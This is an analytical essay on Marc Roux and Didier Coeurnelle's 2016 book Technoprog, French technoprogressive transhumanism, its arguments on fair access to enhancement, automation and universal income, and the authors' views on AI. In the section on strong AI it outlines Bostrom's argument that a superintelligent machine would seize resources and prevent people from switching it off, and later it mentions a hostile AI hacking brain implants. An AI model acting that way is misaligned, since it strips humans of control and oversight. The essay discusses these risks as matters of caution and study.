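# Marc Roux and Didier Coeurnelle's book Technoprog (2016) and its view of AI

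## The book, its authors and French transhumanism

Marc Roux and Didier Coeurnelle's *Technoprog* is a French book about transhumanism, the view that people may and should use science and technology to extend human life and abilities. Its full title is *Technoprog ! Le transhumanisme au service du progrès social* ("transhumanism in the service of social progress"). FYP published the 224-page paperback on 18 March 2016. Roux was then president and Coeurnelle vice-president of the Association française transhumaniste (AFT-Technoprog). They wrote as advocates of technoprogressivism, the left-leaning form of transhumanism, whose supporters want democracies to regulate technology and share its benefits, costs and risks fairly.

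The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), an American think tank with which Roux is affiliated, posted a short English summary of the book in November 2016. According to IEET's *TECHNOPROG, le transhumanisme au service du progrès social* (2016), Roux and Coeurnelle retrace the history of transhumanism, including its controversies and excesses, and set out a programme for the future of humanity. They survey the technologies at some length, covering artificial intelligence alongside connected implants, cyborgs, 3D bioprinting, brain enhancement, robotics and nanotechnology. They also propose a technoprogressive approach to environmental, health and social problems.

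Much of the book is not free to read, and neither the summary nor the bookseller's listing includes a table of contents. The most reliable quotations available are in Gabriel Dorthe's *Malédiction des objets absents* (2019), which quotes pages 13, 14 and 42. Dorthe, a philosopher, joined AFT-Technoprog in 2010 and sat in on its leaders' meetings for years while writing his doctoral thesis. The essayist TomJo, an opponent, quotes a few more passages without page numbers in *Ecologisme et transhumanisme*, an October 2016 text from the French anti-technology group Pièces et main d'œuvre. For most of the detailed argument, a reader without a copy has to rely on Roux and Coeurnelle's talks and articles and on their association's publications, which accompany the book but are no substitute for its wording.

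In the opening passages that Dorthe quotes, Roux and Coeurnelle list technological promises, then write that humanity can now deliberately steer its own biological evolution and that people will inevitably become aware of this. They call this growing awareness transhumanism. They say it began some thirty years earlier in California, where hippies met geeks, while French-speaking Europe shelved it with fantasy and science fiction. The opening seems addressed to a general French-speaking public that has heard of transhumanism as an American curiosity and needs a reason to take it seriously. The appeal is also political, since Pièces et main d'œuvre report that Roux and Coeurnelle present most transhumanists as left-wing, attached to redistributive medicine and opposed to a "two-speed humanity", divided between people who can afford enhancement and people who cannot.

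### The authors

Roux came to transhumanism through Byzantine history. He says in *Why are you Transhuman(ist)?* that he trained as a medieval historian, and that his doctoral work on identities and borders among the Balkan peoples led him to think that all borders are porous, including those of humanity. He left the university, taught for ten years in the Paris suburbs and was active in trade unions and left-wing parties. Later he moved to Greece and spent his spare time on transhumanism. He has spoken at the French National Assembly and testified before the national ethics council.

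Coeurnelle is a Belgian jurist who works in social security and co-chairs Heales, a Belgian association that campaigns for longer healthy lives. Pièces et main d'œuvre identify him as an elected Green in the Brussels commune of Molenbeek. Dorthe reports that Coeurnelle likes to adapt a joke from his years on the left, saying that two transhumanists make an organisation and three make a split.

### What the word covers, and how the movement divided

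The joke has some basis, since transhumanists have not agreed on a definition. Roux and Coeurnelle concede on page 42 that the word has no fixed and uncontested meaning, even among those who apply it to themselves. In November 2015, four months before the book came out, AFT-Technoprog held an online meeting to prepare its members for journalists' questions. Dorthe reports that after an hour of introductions everyone agreed they lacked a clear definition, and that after more than another hour of debate they returned to roughly the one they already had. Dorthe's own definition rests on the premises that there is no reason to think the human species has reached the end of its evolution, and that humans have acquired the means to take charge of what comes next.

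The origin of the word "transhumanism" is also disputed. Transhumanists usually credit the British biologist Julian Huxley, who used it in 1957. Deprez (2020), reviewing a history of the subject by Alexandre Moatti, reports Moatti's case for the French engineer Jean Coutrot, who was using it by 1939. Coutrot wanted to overcome contradictions such as the one between individual and society. Deprez objects that Moatti's definition is very broad and neglects the technological side of transforming human beings, so the case for Coutrot as the source of the word is stronger than the case for him as the founder of the movement.

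Transhumanism in its present sense came out of California. In his January 2017 talk *Entre le désir d'améliorer l'homme et la peur de le perdre*, Roux (2017) traces it to the circle around the philosopher F. M. Esfandiary in the late 1970s and early 1980s, where Max More and Natasha Vita-More met. More wrote the manifesto of extropianism, the libertarian first form of transhumanism. Roux describes the extropians as very individualist, confident that science would always find a solution, and hardly concerned with health risks, the environment or social fairness. He sees their heirs in Silicon Valley, names Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and a supporter of Donald Trump, and exclaims that these people are not progressives.

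He complains that French critics discovered this first transhumanism in the early 2000s and kept describing it after the movement had changed. The word "posthuman" added to the misunderstanding. He points out that American transhumanists use it to mean only a greatly enhanced human, while many French critics take it to mean something that comes after the human and must therefore be inhuman.

In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, a broader body than the extropians' own. The American sociologist James Hughes then gave the movement's left wing its doctrine in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), which Roux sums up as a transhumanism of the left. *Technoprogressive Ideology*, from Hughes's institute, the IEET, ties human flourishing to both technological progress and democratic social change. It holds that innovations can emancipate people once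 democracies have regulated them openly for safety and efficacy and everyone can obtain them on equitable terms. Extropians could accept the innovations, but they disagree with technoprogressives about regulation and guaranteed access.

Roux cites several internal surveys of the world transhumanist association, which then had about 2,000 members. More than 40% identified as technoprogressives, and libertarians came second with around 20%. He gives neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions, and the surveys covered only the association's members, which leaves out the Silicon Valley executives he criticises. Even if the figures are accurate, technoprogressives were the largest group but not a majority, and up to 40% of members belonged to neither camp. The figures are still evidence against treating every transhumanist as a libertarian.

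Roux gives the wrong date for the founding of the IEET. He says Bostrom and Hughes founded it in 1998, the same year as the world association, but Dorthe puts the founding in 2004, after a series of political and personal crises in that association. IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, which marks ten years since a 2014 declaration, looks back on twenty years of the institute's work, which supports Dorthe's date. The think tank therefore appeared in the same year as *Citizen Cyborg*. Organised technoprogressivism was younger than Roux suggests, so the French commentators who first wrote about the movement at the start of the 2000s had less of it to overlook.

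### AFT-Technoprog

France had transhumanists before it had a transhumanist association. Roux mentions a website called Les Mutants, which about ten anonymous contributors ran from 2002 to 2008, and a small, fairly inactive group of supporters of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future science will revive them. The later association grew out of an e-mail list that opened in November 2007. Roux says that he and others founded it in 2009. Dorthe gives the official date as 8 February 2010, with Roux as president and Stéphane Gounari, Alberto Masala and Florent Bergin as the other founders. Insee's *Situation au répertoire SIRENE* (2025), an extract from the French business register, gives the same date. The two years are compatible, since Roux wrote in an e-mail of April 2010 that the group had decided a little over a year earlier to become a formal association.

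The association was tiny. When Dorthe joined in 2010, he received membership number 10, and early in 2011 Roux told him that it had seven active leaders. They lived as far apart as Brussels and a Greek island, so they met online once a month, often past midnight. Money came mainly from subscriptions of 15 or 30 euros. The leaders discussed private sponsors from 2012 onwards but kept postponing a decision because they feared damaging their image and losing control of their message. Dorthe also found that people who openly call themselves transhumanists almost always come from the humanities or the arts and have very little financial backing, which contrasts with the French picture of an ideology run by Californian billionaires.

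The group sought out its critics from the start. At its first public conference, at the Sorbonne in January 2011, it gave a prominent place to the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier, already one of its fiercest opponents in France. It also distanced itself from some of the movement's best-known promises. Roux says that his association does not support cryonics and that many members reject talk of a final victory over death. He adds that the Singularity, the predicted moment after which AI changes civilisation in ways people cannot now foresee, looks to him mostly like spiritual prophecy.

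In the same talk Roux calls the association's growth "exponential". He says it doubled every year for three or four years, going from a little over a dozen members to more than a hundred, and from a hundred sympathisers to a thousand. Dorthe gives similar membership totals, but he takes them from an activity report that Roux wrote, so they do not independently confirm Roux's figures. The association was still small at a hundred members, and Dorthe's impression was that it would collapse if a few very active people left.

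### The Paris conference and the declaration of 2014

The association's largest project before the book was TransVision 2014, a three-day conference in Paris that November and the first international transhumanist meeting in France. Its theme was how human enhancement could serve social justice. In a notice reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *TransVision 2014* (2014), the organisers wrote that earlier international conferences had almost never made this their central question. They acknowledged that French critics often equate American transhumanism with ultra-liberalism, and promised to hear from people who fear that enhancement will deepen inequality. Some opponents stayed outside handing out leaflets, and one attended incognito and wrote a scathing report.

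During the conference, a smaller group drafted a common statement. The group consisted of the members of AFT-Technoprog, Hughes for the IEET, David Wood of the London Futurists and Amon Twyman of the Institute for Social Futurism. Hughes's *Technoprogressive Declaration* (2014) opens with the sentence "The world is unacceptably unequal and dangerous". The group held that emerging technologies could make the world dramatically better or worse. Their core belief was that human emancipation requires both technological progress and democracy.

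Much of the text is about building solidarity with organisations of workers and the unemployed, and with the movements for reproductive rights, drug law reform, disability rights, sexual and gender minorities and digital rights. The link in each case is self-determination, meaning a person's right to decide about their own body and mind. The drafters extend this right to "cognitive liberty" and "genomic choice".

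Their demands of governments are more concrete:

- much more public research into anti-ageing therapies, and access for everyone to the therapies that result;
- faster approval of drugs and medical devices, with no line drawn between therapy and enhancement;
- a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong education for every human being, on the ground that AI and robotics increasingly destroy more jobs than they create;
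- wider rights for all persons, "human or not";
- international cooperation against existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

The guaranteed income is a form of universal income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The drafters do not say how large it should be, who should pay for it, or which institution would secure access to the therapies. Statements of principles normally omit such details, but they are the hardest part of a programme for "social progress" to work out.

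The demand for faster approval is also hard to reconcile with Roux's 2017 talk, in which he argues that new products should undergo far more risk testing before they reach the market than they do now. The two views could both hold if approval procedures waste time on things other than testing, but the declaration does not include this explanation. Roux places technoprogressivism in general on the left, but not all the drafters placed the declaration there. In IEET's *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*, Twyman offers the declaration in a spirit of going beyond left and right where possible.

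*Technoprog* followed sixteen months later. The association's rules did not reflect its name until March 2017, when a new version committed it to technoprogressivism and to preventing health, environmental and social risks. The May 2014 statement of purpose, as Dorthe quotes it, was about spreading ideas on life-extending and enhancing technologies and promoting them. In November 2017, participants at the next TransVision conference, in Brussels, endorsed the declaration again. In a press release reproduced on the blog dw2, the organisers claimed support from transhumanists of twenty countries.

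## The argument for sharing technology fairly

Roux and Coeurnelle share their critics' fear of a two-speed humanity and want the technology anyway. Roux set out most of their reasoning in his talk of January 2017, ten months after the book appeared. Coeurnelle had covered prices and access in an interview with IEET in January 2016, two months before it. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Technologies that change bodies and minds could give people longer, healthier and freer lives.
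2. In an unequal society, the powerful get such technologies first and use them to strengthen their position.
3. Every earlier technology followed the same course, so the cause lies in society and not in enhancement.
4. Governments can correct this by funding research, guaranteeing access and regulating what companies sell.
5. People start life with unequal bodies and minds, which is itself a source of social inequality, and enhancement could reduce it.
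6. Whether humans should change themselves is a separate question from who holds power.

Conclusion: societies should develop enhancement under democratic control and share it, and should not renounce it.

The reply about earlier technologies, the claim about inequalities of birth and the separation from politics come from Roux's talk, not from the known passages of *Technoprog*.

### Who gets new technology first

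Roux accepts the two-speed objection, saying "Le risque est réel" ("the risk is real"). He expects any new technology to entrench inequality at first in a society with very unequal foundations. He thinks the danger is greater now that social democracies are faltering, caught between the giant technology firms and China's ambitions. But he denies that transhumanism is a special case. He argues that new technology has always served rulers first, and concludes that the remedy is political.

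He gives no historical examples. Even if he is right about the pattern, enhancement could produce far more inequality than earlier technologies did. Rich households bought the first refrigerators, and poorer ones caught up when prices fell. A drug that sharpened memory or added decades of working life would improve the abilities people use to compete for jobs and wealth, so an early lead could grow. Many people would die before life extension reached them. Coeurnelle estimates that age-related diseases kill more than 4,000 people an hour. At that rate, about 350 million people would die during a ten-year delay, though no therapy would prevent all of those deaths.

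Coeurnelle told IEET that he expects any period when only the rich have access to be short, for two reasons. First, a therapy can be cheap even if developing it is very expensive. His example is metformin, which costs a few cents a dose and which researchers were then preparing to test against ageing. Second, he expects enormous public pressure for access. If Google found an anti-ageing pill, it could sell it at a high price to millions and become hugely unpopular, or sell it cheaply to billions and become hugely popular. He seriously doubts that the company would choose "to be evil" by charging the high price.

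### An illustration: one therapy, two ways of paying

An example, which is not from the book, shows how much depends on these two reasons. Suppose a company has spent €20 billion developing a treatment that adds ten healthy years, and each course costs €500 to make. In a country of 50 million adults, the richest five million could pay up to €20,000 each, and the other 45 million could pay no more than €1,000 each.

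| Arrangement | What people pay | Adults treated | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at the most profitable price | €20,000 | 5 million | €77.5 billion |
| Sale at a price everyone can afford | €1,000 | 50 million | €5 billion |
| Public health insurance | €15,500 from each richer adult, €1,000 from each of the others | 50 million | €77.5 billion |

On the open market, the company earns most by charging €20,000, and nine in ten adults go without the treatment. The public pressure Coeurnelle describes would change the company's decision only if it valued its popularity at more than €72 billion. Under public insurance, everyone gets the treatment and the company earns just as much, while richer adults pay less than the market price. A government that bargained hard could pay the company less than it would earn on the open market.

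If each course instead cost €10,000 to make, treating everyone would cost €500 billion, before any development costs. If poorer adults still paid €1,000, each richer adult would have to contribute €91,000 to cover production. The insurer would have to ration the treatment or wait for the cost to fall. Coeurnelle names gene therapy as the most promising approach in the longer term, and it may not be as cheap to make as metformin. Public funding is therefore a convincing answer to the two-speed objection for cheap pills, but a much less certain one for treatments that are expensive to produce.

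### Inequalities of birth

Roux also suggests that renouncing enhancement could harm disadvantaged people. He says that technoprogressives intend to keep fighting social inequality, but that physical and cognitive inequalities at birth are an important source of it. He argues that a growing ability to intervene in living things could make it easier for everyone to flourish, though it would never entirely remove chance.

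He does not estimate how much social inequality begins at birth. Equal access to treatments would not be enough to reduce it. If two people score 80 and 120 on a measure of ability and a treatment adds 20 points to each, the gap is still 40. The gap narrows only if the treatment does more for people who start with less, as a cure for a disabling genetic disease would. The claim therefore supports prioritizing treatments that help the worst-off, which is a narrower policy than making every enhancement available to all.

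Roux also argues that social origins would matter less if people lived much longer. Most people go through school, training, a job and retirement once, which gives them roughly one chance to succeed. Over a much longer life, they could alternate between training and work and start again from zero several times. But wealthy people would also have more time to build up their savings. Savings that grow by 3% a year roughly triple in 40 years and multiply more than tenfold in 80. Without taxes on wealth or limits on how long people keep powerful posts, longer lives could increase the inequality Roux hopes to reduce.

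### Public money, precaution and debate

Coeurnelle wants public institutions to make research against ageing a priority because he thinks therapies for everybody would be socially and economically useful. In *Transhumanism and Degrowth*, an essay addressed to opponents of economic growth, Roux (2015) suggests that something other than the free market could set the price of therapies, but he does not say what. He also mentions in passing that technoprogressives favour a universal income.

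Roux argues for a "right to slowness" because people need time to check the benefits and risks of an innovation, although doing nothing can also be dangerous. In the 2017 talk, he calls for more testing, based on a precautionary principle "reasonably applied". He also wants the widest possible public debate and insists that new techniques do not replace education, law or political action.

Coeurnelle, by contrast, complains that American and European laws protecting citizens and regulating animal research make it very hard to test therapies quickly. He thinks dying people who give informed consent to experimental treatments are probably luckier than those who receive only standard drugs. The two positions are compatible if regulators let trials start more easily but demand more evidence before a product goes on sale. In 2018, however, the association's leaders moved towards less caution.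 Dorthe reports that they called for revising the precautionary principle in the French constitution. They objected that "absolute scientific certainty" is often an impossible standard and that the vague wording makes the principle apply too widely.

Precaution can itself make access unequal. Dorthe notes that both critics and transhumanists often expect people to get round strict national rules by travelling to more permissive countries. Only those with money could do so. The American political theorist Francis Fukuyama, a prominent opponent of transhumanism, replies that this is no reason to give up legislating and that international regulation is possible. Roux and Coeurnelle's argument depends on such regulation being possible, since a public insurer in one country cannot guarantee fair access to a treatment sold only in another.

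### Ecology and population

Sharing life extension with everyone raises the question of whether the planet could support it. On page 118 of *Technoprog*, which Dorthe cites, Roux and Coeurnelle acknowledge that environmental upheaval caused by human activity is the existential risk people now mention most, but they doubt that it could end the species.

Roux agrees with the opponents of growth that believing in infinite growth in a finite world is absurd and dangerous. He argues that life extension would help. He says families in almost all societies have fewer children when adults can expect to live longer, so radical life extension should eventually depopulate the Earth. He also expects consumption to fall, because older people have already paid for homes and children, and because healthcare costs the most in the last years of ageing.

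The arithmetic supports only part of this. In a stable population, the number of people equals yearly births multiplied by the average lifespan. A country with 800,000 births a year and an average lifespan of 80 years has 64 million people. If the average lifespan rises to 160 years, births must fall to 400,000 a year to keep the population at 64 million. At 1.5 children per woman, below the replacement rate of about 2.1, births take roughly two generations to halve. The population would grow before it shrank, during decades that matter greatly for the climate.

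The historical link may not hold either. Much of the past gain in life expectancy came from fewer children dying, and parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer of them. An anti-ageing therapy would instead extend the lives of older people, and if it also prolonged fertility, people might start second families at 70. Pièces et main d'œuvre dismiss the supposed benefits as hypotheses. Roux worries about the opposite danger, that a society with few children would lose its dynamism.

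Coeurnelle adds that people who expect to live much longer will care more about the distant future. Dorthe finds this line of argument out of proportion, since it sets a single factor, longevity, against a systemic crisis of climate, resources and ways of life. His criticism is fair, because longer lives might eventually reduce some pressures but would not replace an environmental policy.

### Moral enhancement

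Roux says the greatest hope of many transhumanists is moral enhancement, the use of biological means to improve people's behaviour. He argues that the human brain has not changed in 200,000 years, and that aggression, the drive to dominate and possess, and limited empathy helped people survive in the Palaeolithic but now conflict with modern values. Neuroscience might let people adjust these tendencies, though he calls this a hypothesis that still needs testing. In the essay on degrowth, he imagines people choosing to increase their empathy and reduce the need for material security that drives them to consume.

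Roux and Coeurnelle nevertheless distrust the best-known proposal of this kind. In 2012 the philosophers Matthew Liao, Anders Sandberg and Rebecca Roache suggested fighting climate change by making people smaller, intolerant to meat or more altruistic. Roux told Dorthe that this was a "politics of despair", which turned transhumanism from liberation towards restriction. But Roux's distinction is a fine one, because Liao and his colleagues also wanted the changes to be voluntary, with incentives such as tax breaks, and a treatment that weakens the desire to consume is a restriction too.

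Voluntary treatment has a further weakness, because the people who most enjoy dominating others have the least reason to take it. Pièces et main d'œuvre object that a lack of empathy is not the problem. In their view, owners, elected officials and administrators act rationally in their own interests, and opponents should overthrow them, not moralise them. Roux, by contrast, suggests that without better moral dispositions all revolutions may be "eternal" new beginnings. This is hard to reconcile with his political remedy for the two-speed risk. If unimproved humans cannot change anything fundamental, they can hardly be relied on to share enhancement fairly, which they would have to do before moral enhancement could reach everyone.

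### Can transhumanism be separated from politics?

Roux warns against rejecting transhumanism wholesale. For him, its fundamental question is whether human beings have a fixed essence or are always becoming something else, and how they should take responsibility for steering their own evolution. He calls this question independent of any political interpretation. Dorthe reports that Roux and Coeurnelle take a similar view in the book's introduction, where they propose "becoming human" as a watchword (p. 15).

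The movement's history gives him some support, since libertarians and socialists have both held that humans may change themselves. Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist who helped found the IEET, wrote in 2007 that transhumanism and technoprogressivism overlap little, and that he pursued goals such as affordable healthcare through other movements and parties. The French association split over the same point in 2017, while choosing a slogan. Coeurnelle and Roux wanted it to include the word "solidaire" ("based on solidarity"), but another member objected that the association should not interfere in people's private lives. "For a transhumanism of solidarity" won a first vote with only eight voters, but "Être humain, demain" ("being human, tomorrow") won a second with nearly forty. Dorthe counts the dispute among the association's deepest crises.

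These cases show that people can agree about changing humans while disagreeing about power, but a society deciding whether to go ahead may still need to ask who is in control. In the same talk, Roux says that the giants of Silicon Valley are mostly the ones who make "le transhumanisme réel" ("actually existing transhumanism"). He lists their work on deep learning, self-driving cars, a contact lens that measures blood sugar, and ageing research at Google's company Calico. By his account, private firms already choose which enhancements to develop and in what order. Roux's question about responsibility is also partly political, because someone must decide on behalf of the "we" who steer evolution.

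His separation refutes one bad argument, that enhancement must be wrong because Peter Thiel supports it. It does not establish anything further, because Roux has already accepted that new technology in an unequal society tends to reinforce inequality. The case for going ahead therefore depends on the political remedy arriving in time.

According to Dorthe, *Technoprog* uses "GAFA", the French acronym for Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, only once, on page 199. This need not mean that the book neglects these firms, and Dorthe thinks the acronym encourages a feeling of helplessness by lumping different companies and laws together. But a programme for sharing technology needs a way to make such companies share. In his interview, Coeurnelle pointed to Google's concern for its popularity, but he preferred large public investment in ageing research, which he said was not happening at the time.

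## What the authors say about AI and automation

The known quotations from *Technoprog* do not mention AI, robots or work. IEET's summary of 2016 lists AI and robotics among the technologies Roux and Coeurnelle survey, but the passage on existential risk that Dorthe cites, on page 118, is about the environment. In January 2016 Coeurnelle announced the book to IEET under another title, *Technoprogressisme: la convergence technologique au service du progrès social*. "Convergence" presumably means the coming together of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, which would obviously have included AI. The evidence for the two men's opinions on AI comes from a talk by Roux, an interview with Coeurnelle and an article by a colleague, all from 2014 to 2017.

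### Automation and the end of work

The colleague's article, Gazengel's *The Labor Transition* (2014), is the fullest treatment of work. In it, he asks whether society should prepare for an "end of work". BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network, lists Roux as the author and Cyril Gazengel only as the translator. But IEET, which published the article, credits Gazengel and explains that he wrote it in French and translated it, and that Roux posted it "on his behalf". Gazengel is therefore the author. He was a computer engineer in banking and a staff member of the association, and he had already given a talk in Paris on automation and employment in 2013. Roux evidently thought the article worth publishing, but he may not have agreed with all of it.

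Gazengel begins by explaining why earlier fears of machines did not come true. Whenever machines replaced workers in one kind of job, the economy created other jobs fast enough to absorb them. Farm labourers moved into factories, and factory workers later moved into services. Manufacturers also moved to countries where people were still leaving the land, which kept wages there low. Once enough people have left, at what economists call the Lewis turning point, wages start to rise. Gazengel thinks China may already have reached that point. He sees this as one reason the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced in 2011 that it wanted to replace a million workers with robots, since it could then cut costs without moving again.

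He thinks the next round may go differently because machines are entering services as well. Some "lights-out" factories, named for needing no lighting for workers, already run for 30 days without human intervention between monthly maintenance visits. Outside industry, he says, expert systems can replace doctors in diagnosis and traders in finance. If machines take over services too, displaced workers have no obvious sector to move into.

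Work would then end only if jobs kept disappearing faster than new ones appeared. If an economy loses 3% of its jobs every year and creates new ones amounting to 2%, employment shrinks by about 1% a year, and roughly a quarter of the jobs are gone after 30 years. With the two figures reversed, employment grows by about a third over the same period. Gazengel speaks of a "runaway phenomenon" but estimates neither rate, and one company's announcement and a few unmanned factories cannot show that more jobs are being lost than created.

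His medical example is also weak, because a machine that outperforms doctors at diagnosis has taken over only one of their many tasks. Jarrige (2025), in *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, reviews a rival account by the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell, who argues that AI extends the old factory practice of breaking work into small fragments. If Carbonell is right, most people will keep their jobs, but the jobs will get worse. A universal income might help them refuse the worst jobs, but it would give them no say over how employers use AI.

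Gazengel also suspects that people resist new machines because they cannot imagine a society organised differently. He tells the story of Heron of Alexandria, who built a rudimentary steam engine in the first century and showed it to the sages, who asked what they would then do with their slaves. Gazengel admits that this is a fable and cites the British researcher John Landels, who argued in 1978 that the engine probably failed because it used too much energy. Landels's explanation is more useful, because employers adopt a machine when it costs less than the labour it saves. It also fits the case of Foxconn, which turned to robots as Chinese wages rose.

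### Universal income and two other answers

Gazengel proposes universal income as a way to avoid a future in which a few heirs live in luxury and everyone else is destitute. The declaration of 2014 demands a guaranteed income for the same reason. Gazengel responds to the common objection that such payments discourage work by saying that this hardly matters if machines are doing the work, and that experiments in the United States and Canada found only a small effect. A reader commented that during Mincome, the Canadian experiment, mothers spent more time with their newborns and pupils did better at school, and Gazengel agreed that this was not idleness. But the experiments were temporary and took place in economies that still had jobs, so they are weak evidence about a permanent income in an economy with too few.

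He also lists the objections that the payments would cause inflation, trap people on welfare, cost too much, or create a society of people living on unearned income and afraid of change. He leaves the question open. Cost is the most serious objection, and he does not work out how automation changes it. In an imaginary country of 50 million adults, where wages total €1,600 billion a year and profits €800 billion, paying every adult €1,000 a month would cost €600 billion a year, which a 37.5% tax on wages would cover. If machines halved the wage bill and profits rose by the same amount, the country would be no poorer, but the tax would raise only €300 billion. The other €300 billion would have to come from the owners of the machines, at about 19% of their profits. A universal income for the end of work therefore depends on a government's power to tax companies that can move abroad, as does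 the rest of the authors' case for redistribution.

Gazengel's second proposal is cheaper education. He cites Khan Academy's free video lessons and an online Stanford course on AI by Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig, which drew 58,000 people. With a universal income to live on while they studied, workers could keep moving into new occupations as they always have. He expects 3D printing and crowdfunding to help too, because people could make and finance a product without a factory or a bank. Retraining is a good answer if automation is partial, but it does little if there are no occupations left to retrain for, and Gazengel opens the article by doubting that there will be any.

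Gazengel's last proposal, which he calls much more speculative, is to enhance workers. He considers genetic changes, implants and mind uploading (copying a person's mind onto a computer). The economist Robin Hanson has imagined an economy in which uploaded copies work at electronic speed. In Gazengel's version, the biological originals live on the proceeds. He wonders whether the copies might become aware enough to refuse this servitude.

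Roux's January 2017 doubts about uploading make that worry worse. He thinks conscious minds on a non-biological substrate are possible in the long run but probably very far off, and that an uploaded mind might well be an entirely different person from the original. In that case the original would be living off someone else's forced labour. Enhancing people for the labour market also invites the charge, made in *Le transhumanisme au service de l’idéologie du travail* (2023), that the movement serves an ideology of work. Gazengel insists that society must not ostracise those who refuse enhancement, but it is hard to see how they would escape that if employers wanted only enhanced workers.

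### The Singularity and strong AI

Roux's two main statements about advanced AI, both from the same talk, seem to conflict. He dismisses the Singularity as "une eschatologie spirituelle", a spiritual doctrine of the end times. Yet his best example of how seriously technoprogressives take risk is the fear of strong AI ("IA forte"), a machine whose general intelligence equals or exceeds that of humans.

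Roux's objections to the Singularity are brief. He says that several of its basic principles are shaky and that its account of history has no substance. His main objection is that its supporters have turned Moore's law into a "mantra". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Roux points out that it is a conjecture and that it had begun to break down. But believers in the Singularity, he says, generalise it far beyond chips and keep invoking exponential growth as a slogan.

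A simple calculation supports Roux. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty years, but intelligence need not grow at the same pace. If each further step in ability took ten times as much computing power, a machine would advance one step about every six and a half years, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. Believers in the Singularity reply that capable AI would speed up AI research, so the steps would come closer and closer together. Roux does not address this argument, which is better than the one from Moore's law and does not depend on it.

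On strong AI he credits Nick Bostrom, whose ten years of work and book *Superintelligence* supplied the arguments that, by Roux's account, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates took up in their public warning of 2015. In outline, Bostrom's argument runs:

1. People may one day build a machine that is far more intelligent than they are.
2. Great intelligence can serve almost any goal, including goals that are bad for people.
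3. Whatever its goal, such a machine would usually have reason to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching it off.
4. A machine that much more capable than humans could succeed in both.

Conclusion: people need to know how to give such a machine safe goals before they build it.

The case for precautions doesn't depend on a predicted date or an exponential curve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone builds strong AI this century, and a 10% chance that it then wipes out humanity. The combined chance is 1%, which is more than enough to justify precautions when eight billion lives are at stake. Roux can therefore consistently reject the prophecy and keep the warning. His materialism also supports his position, because someone who thinks another kind of matter could produce a conscious mind has little reason to declare strong AI impossible.

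Roux does not explain whether he fears that a machine would go from human level to far beyond it within days or over decades. Over decades, people might notice a mistake and repair it, but within days nobody would have time to. Bostrom takes the fast case very seriously, but it is close to the Singularity that Roux derides.

Strong AI is also an odd choice as the best example of specifically technoprogressive caution. Roux can claim Bostrom as a founder of the organised movement, but Bostrom's argument is about keeping control of machines and has nothing to do with sharing their benefits. Musk, who is not a technoprogressive, accepted it. The example refutes the notion that transhumanists never worry about technology, but it gives much less support to Roux's claim that the movement's left wing worries more than the rest.

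### AI in research on ageing

Coeurnelle's interest in AI is more practical. He wants it to help people live longer. In the January 2016 interview with IEET, he said that even the best combination of existing drugs would probably not have extended the life of Jeanne Calment, who died at 122, by more than a few months or years. Without AI "and/or" huge investments, he thought, people might wait many more years for a breakthrough. He therefore wanted longevity campaigners to use and improve "intelligent" systems for fundamental research on ageing, and researchers to run as many experiments as possible on computers or in vitro first.

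He mentions a proposal by Josh Mitteldorf and Edouard Debonneuil to test combinations of promising products on mice, in the hope that a few would reinforce one another. With 100 candidate products, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. No laboratory could test them all on mice, so a program that picked out the few hundred most likely to work would be valuable even if it was often wrong.

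Such a program needs data to learn from. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that AI mastered language and images because companies could take billions of real examples from the internet, and that this success is no sign that it could easily cure diseases or ageing. Even so, the longevity news site Lifespan.io reports on its *artificial intelligence* page that Vadim Gladyshev and his colleagues have used an AI-based system to find a wide variety of potential interventions. It also describes a start-up's "world model" of a cell, which is close to the computer experiments Coeurnelle hoped for.

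Potential interventions still have to go through trials, and trials of ageing are slow because people age slowly. If finding a therapy took ten years and testing it took another ten, an AI that cut the search to one year would reduce the total from twenty years to eleven. Coeurnelle's case for AI is reasonable given that saving, but AI would leave the trials, the slowest part of the work, about as long as before.

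Coeurnelle gave another interview, titled *Life Extension and Existential Risks*, at a longevity conference in Madrid in 2017. The title suggests that he connected the two subjects. The notice reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Didier Coeurnelle* mentions only his projects and his advice on promoting rejuvenation research, not any view on AI.

### From 2017 to 2026

It is harder to establish what either man thinks of language models, superintelligence or a pause in AI development. Coeurnelle has remained active, but his Lifespan.io profile, which lists him as a board member of AFT-Technoprog, describes his work entirely in terms of longevity.

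*Transhumanism and AI*, an essay written after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, is the closest thing to a later statement from the French Transhumanist Association. Its author posted it on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed, and commented there that it was originally for the association's website. Neither the essay nor the comment identifies the writer as Roux or Coeurnelle or presents the text as the association's position, so it is best read as one contributor's survey.

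The survey finds no agreement among transhumanists. Some, such as Humanity+ president Ben Goertzel, think the existential risk from AI is low. A second group accepts a high risk for the benefits, a third welcomes machines as humanity's successors, and a fourth wants technology to advance as fast as possible. A fifth, in which the essay places Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants to slow or halt the development of advanced AI. According to the essay, AI safety researchers put the probability of human extinction from AI at 30% on average. People who already fear extinction from AI are more likely to go into AI safety, so the figure is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

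The essay contradicts Gazengel's third proposal, on enhancement. It rejects improving people so that they can compete with AI for jobs, because AI needs no sleep and can copy itself instantly. When people invented the tractor, the essay notes, they reorganised society so that fewer people had to spend fourteen hours a day in the fields, rather than giving farm workers giant wheels. It also rejects merging with AI through brain implants, since AI will probably overtake humans before such implants are common, and a hostile AI might hack them. The essay concludes that people should design AI that shares their values. It does not call for a pause, but it expects superhuman AI far sooner than Roux seemed to in 2017.

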